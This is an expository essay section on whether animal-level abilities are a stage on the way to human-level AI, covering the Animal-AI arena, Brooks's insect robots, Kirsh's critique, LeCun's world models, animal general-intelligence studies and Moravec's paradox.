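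Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024), in *Articulated Animal AI*, consider the sphere too crude to represent an animal. They built a version of the arena in which the agent has four jointed legs, and added a test of moving over rough ground. The legs make more realistic tests possible, but an agent that can't walk will also fail every test of memory, so they had to add an even easier starting level where the agent just learns to reach food in front of it.

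Surprisingly, no animal seems to have been tested in the arena. *Challenge Accepted* (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019) gave direct comparison between animals and AI as the aim of the competition. Three years later, the study with children described itself as a stepping stone towards such comparisons. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a newer version of the arena, mentions experiments in which primates moved around a different virtual world, AP Explorer 3D, on a screen. The experimenters did not test any AI systems in that world.

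Comparisons between animals and AI systems therefore set an animal's behaviour in a laboratory against a program's behaviour in a simulation. This can be misleading, as with the children who couldn't work the hook in the game. A crow that gets food out of a real tube might do no better than those children if it had to steer a sphere. In that case, a program's failure at the same task would not show that it was less capable than a crow. To find out, someone would have to teach crows or chimpanzees to play the game. The designers of the newer version kept its controls simple partly so that animals such as primates could use it.

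## Whether animal-level ability is a stage on the way to human-level ability

Suppose someone taught crows to play the Animal-AI game and an AI system then beat them. This would be progress toward AGI only if crow-level ability is a stage on the way to human-level ability.

"On the way" could mean that engineers need animal-level ability in order to reach human-level ability. It could also mean only that animal-level ability tends to come first, which would be enough for measuring progress. In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described tests whose questions form a strict order, so that anyone who gets a hard question right also gets every easier one right. Someone who scores 3 out of 5 on such a test must have answered the three easiest questions correctly. If the abilities of insects, rats, chimpanzees and people formed a Guttman scale, evaluators could report the most advanced animal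 that AI had matched without needing a theory of how any of these animals think.

### The whole iguana

AI researchers in the 1970s couldn't model a whole human mind, so they modelled separate abilities, such as playing chess or understanding simple stories. In *Why Not the Whole Iguana?* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested modelling all of a simpler creature instead, because a model of one ability built in isolation might work in a way that would never fit with the rest of a mind. The creature could be imaginary, such as a three-wheeled iguana from Mars, as long as it had to cope with an environment of its own.

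Simple animals also seemed to offer a quicker route to a complete theory. In *Eliminate the Middletoad!* (1987), Dennett wrote that the toad might be the first creature whose whole brain was within the reach of science. But neuroscientists still can't fully explain how a roundworm's 302 nerve cells produce its behaviour, even though biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of them in 1986. If evaluators needed a complete theory of the iguana, they might also have to wait a long time.

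Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built complete, insect-like robots. Most robots of the time made a model of their surroundings, planned a route and then moved. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes robots that worked in layers, without a central model. The lowest layer of a robot called Allen treated each object its sonar detected as a force pushing it away, with closer objects pushing harder. The second layer added a pull in a random direction about every ten seconds, and the third made Allen head for distant places. The lower layers kept running, so Allen still avoided obstacles while it explored.

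Another robot, Herbert, took empty soda cans from people's desks. One part of the robot found a can and lined the robot up with it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to search when its own sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, it carried on as if it had found the can itself.

Brooks thought that most of the difficulty of building a mind lies at this level, because evolution took so long to reach it. By his dates, life began about 3.5 billion years ago, fish appeared 550 million years ago and insects 450 million years ago. Humans arrived 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Evolution therefore took about 87% of that time to reach insects, and humans have existed for less than 0.1% of it. Brooks concluded that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must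 be "rather simple" for a creature that can already move, sense its surroundings and stay alive.

The 87% figure is misleading, since for most of that time there were no animals with significant behaviour. But even counting from the first fish, humans have existed for only the last 0.5% of the time. The main problem is that evolution was not directed at producing reasoning. Reasoning may have come late because it required a very unlikely step, not because it was easy to add. Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while language seems to have evolved once.

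Brooks also considers a rival explanation, that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged. If so, AI researchers could skip insect-level ability and start with symbols. He rejects this because robots that relied on symbols did worse than robots like his. That was true in 1990, but it shows only that symbols were a bad way to make a robot navigate an office.

Brooks himself skipped the stages between insect and human. He told Jackson, for *He saw that it was good* (1999), that the insect stage had taken ten years and that he had planned to build a reptile next, then a small mammal. "But I saw my own mortality getting in the way," he said, so he went straight to a humanoid robot called Cog. In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), Brooks and Stein called this a "quantum leap" from their earlier mobile robots. Dennett, who also joined the project, describes in *Consciousness in Human and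 Robot Minds* (1994) plans to give Cog an artificial infancy in which it would learn from experience, and to build what it learned into its successor.

Two of the best-known advocates of starting with simple animals had therefore moved on to humans before anyone had built the iguana. According to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, Brooks was hoping in 2005 for a robot with a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's ability to recognise objects. He said robots had become fairly good at finding their way around, but none manipulated its environment.

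### Soda cans and coffee cups

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, doubted from the start that insect skills would lead to human ones. He was answering Brooks's suggestion that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh used "concept" to mean the ability to pick out what several things have in common and combine that feature freely with other ideas. Someone with the concept "red" can apply it to apples and paint, and can wonder what a red dog would look like.

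Kirsh granted that creatures can do a lot without concepts. A person can finish a jigsaw puzzle by looking for the right corners and edges, without planning ahead, because a correctly placed piece never gets in the way of a later one. But Kirsh listed five sorts of activity in which what a creature can currently see isn't enough to guide it:

- dealing with others whose behaviour it has to predict;
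- preparing for things that are out of sight or in the future;
- using advice or a recipe, which someone else has described from another point of view;
- solving problems, such as making room for a new pot in a full refrigerator;
- creative activities, including much of language.

Making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring might need only Herbert's sort of control, but someone also has to work out how many cups to bring and whether they can carry the loaded tray safely to the parlour.

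Brooks expected to reach such activities by adding layers, but Kirsh explained why that might never work. If a robot's hand closes on soda cans because it detects a red streak and a shiny circle, that does not help it pick up a coffee cup. Engineers can add a layer for cups and another for flyswatters, but each layer helps with only one more type of object. A robot that represented cans and cups as similar things to grasp could transfer what it knew from one to the other. The same problem arises when something goes wrong. A radio repairer who has tried all the usual fixes can reason about possible causes of the fault, while a layered robot can only try a simpler behaviour or give up.

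Kirsh also explained the speed of recent evolution differently. Once people had language, they could teach each other and build up knowledge over generations, and culture passes on information much faster than genes do. On this view, people developed higher skills quickly because they had a new way of learning, so that speed doesn't show that those skills are a small addition to an insect's.

Kirsh replied that the 97% figure depends on how one counts abilities. If walking counts as one ability, and each game, trade and form of etiquette also counts as one, then most human abilities involve concepts. The same difficulty arose in the 2025 definition of AGI, whose designers had to weight ten domains.

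Language models now do much of what is on Kirsh's list, such as following recipes, taking advice and writing stories, and they learned to do so without first acquiring an insect's skills. This supports Kirsh's view that the two sets of abilities are largely separate. It counts somewhat against his view that a system needs symbolic representations, at least if that means symbols that engineers put there, because nobody wrote a concept of "cup" into a language model.

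### Beavers, squirrels and cats

The idea of using animals as targets returned in the 2020s. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test". Zador and colleagues objected that Turing's original test covers conversation but leaves out the ability to perceive and act in the physical world, which people share with animals. In the new test, evaluators would compare how an artificial system and a real animal interact with their surroundings. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

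The embodied Turing test requires little theory of cognition, because biologists can describe a dam without knowing how a beaver thinks. But each species has its own test, and there is no obvious way to rank the tests. If one laboratory builds a good artificial beaver and another builds a good artificial squirrel, the results don't show which laboratory is closer to general intelligence, or how far either has to go.

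Yann LeCun, one of Zador's co-authors, prefers to use cats as his example. In May 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he wrote that people needed at least a hint of how to design something smarter than a house cat before they worried about controlling AI much smarter than themselves. A cat can judge a jump it has never made and remember where it last saw a mouse. LeCun thinks it can do this because it has a world model, an internal means of predicting what will happen next and what its own actions will change.

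Part of LeCun's argument compares the data a child receives with the data used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun infers that text alone provides too little information for human-level intelligence. But most of what reaches the eye is nearly identical to what reached it a moment earlier, so the byte count overstates how much a child can learn from it. Children born blind also develop general intelligence.

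While LeCun was at Meta, he and his colleagues tested the idea with a system called V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video to predict abstract summaries of missing parts instead of individual pixels. They then used 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot arm's movements change a scene. To move an object, the system compares the predicted effects of various movements with a picture of the desired result and chooses the movements that should bring the scene closest to it. In laboratories it had not seen in training, it picked up objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the object. This is a good result for so little robot data, but the system needs a picture of the goal, whereas an animal such as a cat can hunt without one.

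LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his own company, AMI Labs, has staked $1.03 billion on world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article reports that preprints by LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the approach but found that current models still fail easily when conditions change. In July, LeCun was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. AMI has disclosed little about what it has built. In September, its vice-president for world models said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

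LeCun also often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He is criticizing how slowly machines learn. Chollet set out to measure how quickly they learn, and researchers can do that without deciding whether cat-level ability is a stage on the way to human-level ability.

### One scale for several species

Ranking animals on a single scale would make more sense if they all had some amount of the same general ability. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through a maze and avoiding a bright light. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in the mice's performance.

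This pattern is weaker than it may sound. If each of five tests has the same correlation *r* with every other, the first principal component captures (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the variation. Unrelated tests would give 20%, and 38% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 such correlations from studies of many species and found an average of 0.185, which they considered rather weak support for general intelligence in animals.

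Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but wanted further tests of whether the statistical factor reflects a real ability to reason and learn. In a reply published alongside the review, David Shuker and colleagues argued that the factor is a statistical abstraction that doesn't show what happens in an animal's mind or how it evolved. Krakauer's distinction between psychometric and psychological *g* makes much the same point about language models.

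A strong factor among mice would only rank mice. It couldn't show how far a mouse is from a rat, because their scores have no common unit. Comparing species requires data from many of them, which Simon Reader and colleagues assembled in 2011 by counting published reports of tool use, innovation, deception, social learning and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the rest. This is the best evidence that species can be ranked on a single scale of ability, but it covers only primates, and the counts depend partly on what biologists noticed and thought worth publishing.

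Outside the primates, the order soon no longer holds. A Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Most people would do badly at this, but nobody would rank the bird above people in general intelligence.

### Proofs before housework

Around the turn of the century, Hans Moravec gave one of the clearest versions of the view that machines will reach animal-level ability before human-level ability. He expected robots with the minds of lizards by about 2010, mice by 2020, monkeys by 2030 and humans by 2040. He based this forecast on computing power. According to his *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, imitating a rat's brain would take about 50 billion instructions per second, and a human's almost 100 trillion. Personal computers in 1999 had enough computing power to match an insect but not a goldfish.

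On Moravec's timetable, robots in 2026 should be somewhere between a mouse and a monkey, and human-level reasoning should still be more than a decade off. Powerful enough hardware arrived earlier than he predicted. A single Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform about 1,000 trillion simple operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure for a human brain, though his instructions and the chip's operations aren't quite equivalent. AI also didn't gain abilities in the order he predicted. By late 2026 it had settled famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which almost no person could have made progress on.

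Robots have progressed much more unevenly, improving fastest at locomotion. When humanoid robots ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, only six of 21 finished, and the fastest took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later the winner took about 50 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance.

Robots have been slower to learn to handle objects. In 2024, two Google DeepMind robot arms tied shoelaces, a six-year-old's skill that Brooks had hoped to see in robots, but only after people had demonstrated the task thousands of times by remote control. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, AI systems attempted 50 household chores by controlling a robot in simulated homes. The winner earned 26% of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished chores.

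Unfamiliar places are harder still, but robots have made progress there too. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 by having it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it. After training in about 100 other homes, it did nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test homes. Late that year another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have employees steer it remotely through chores it couldn't yet do alone. Robots' hands have probably improved since then, but in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) Zador still puts animals "from ants to octopuses" far ahead of robots in dexterity.

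Moravec's paradox is that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had longer to perfect perception and movement.

If evolutionary age alone explained which skills are hard for machines, the oldest skills should be the hardest. Legs are far older than hands that can tie a knot, but robots can now outrun people and still struggle with chores. Differences in training fit the facts better. Engineers can let thousands of simulated robots practise walking at once, but folding cloth or a slipping lace is much harder to simulate. Computers can check proofs automatically, so a model can practise on millions of maths problems. Text is also far more plentiful than robot data. A person would need more than 80,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words)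 that Meta used to train Llama 3, while Physical Intelligence trained its first robot model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over a year. The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls this the "100,000-year data gap".

Either way, the ladder fails as a Guttman scale, because AI can now do things at the top of it while failing at some in the middle. The highest animal AI has matched is therefore a poor measure of its progress. An evaluator who used the ladder in September 2026 would have missed the Navier–Stokes result. The performance of agents in the Animal-AI competition also didn't follow the test's order of difficulty, even though every task took place in the same simple arena.

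### What a rat has and a language model may lack

Someone who thinks animal-level ability is a stage on the way to human-level ability can accept all of this and reply that AI gained the later abilities first and still has to acquire the earlier ones. On this view, the abilities that animals have and AI lacks are exactly what separates AI from general intelligence, so tests based on animals are now more useful than tests of mathematics.

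The reply is quite convincing for some abilities. A rat can remember the location of a hidden platform in a water maze for weeks, while GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the 2025 definition of AGI. Zador says that even the simplest animals live on their own for years, finding their way and their food without supervision, though a laboratory roundworm lives only for weeks. Learning continuously and coping alone are cognitive abilities, and an AI system that lacked them would fall short of AGI on almost any definition.

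The argument is less convincing for physical skill. None of the ten domains in the 2025 definition covers movement, so a system could score 100% without being able to pick up a cup. Under Nilsson's employment test, that would be a serious failure, because cleaners and plumbers are paid for work that requires hands. But a person who becomes paralysed from the neck down is no less intelligent, even though they can no longer make tea. They still understand cups, trays and hot water, and LeCun thinks language models can't get that understanding from text.

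Researchers could test that claim without ranking abilities in stages or explaining how a cat's mind works. They could train one model on text alone and another on the same text plus a large amount of video and robot experience, giving the first enough extra text to make the comparison fair. They could then ask both to solve written problems about unfamiliar physical situations, such as how to get a wardrobe down a narrow staircase. If the second model did much better, animal-like experience would be contributing to general intelligence. If the two did equally well, a robot's clumsiness would still be a reason not to trust it with physical work, but little reason to doubt its ability to reason.
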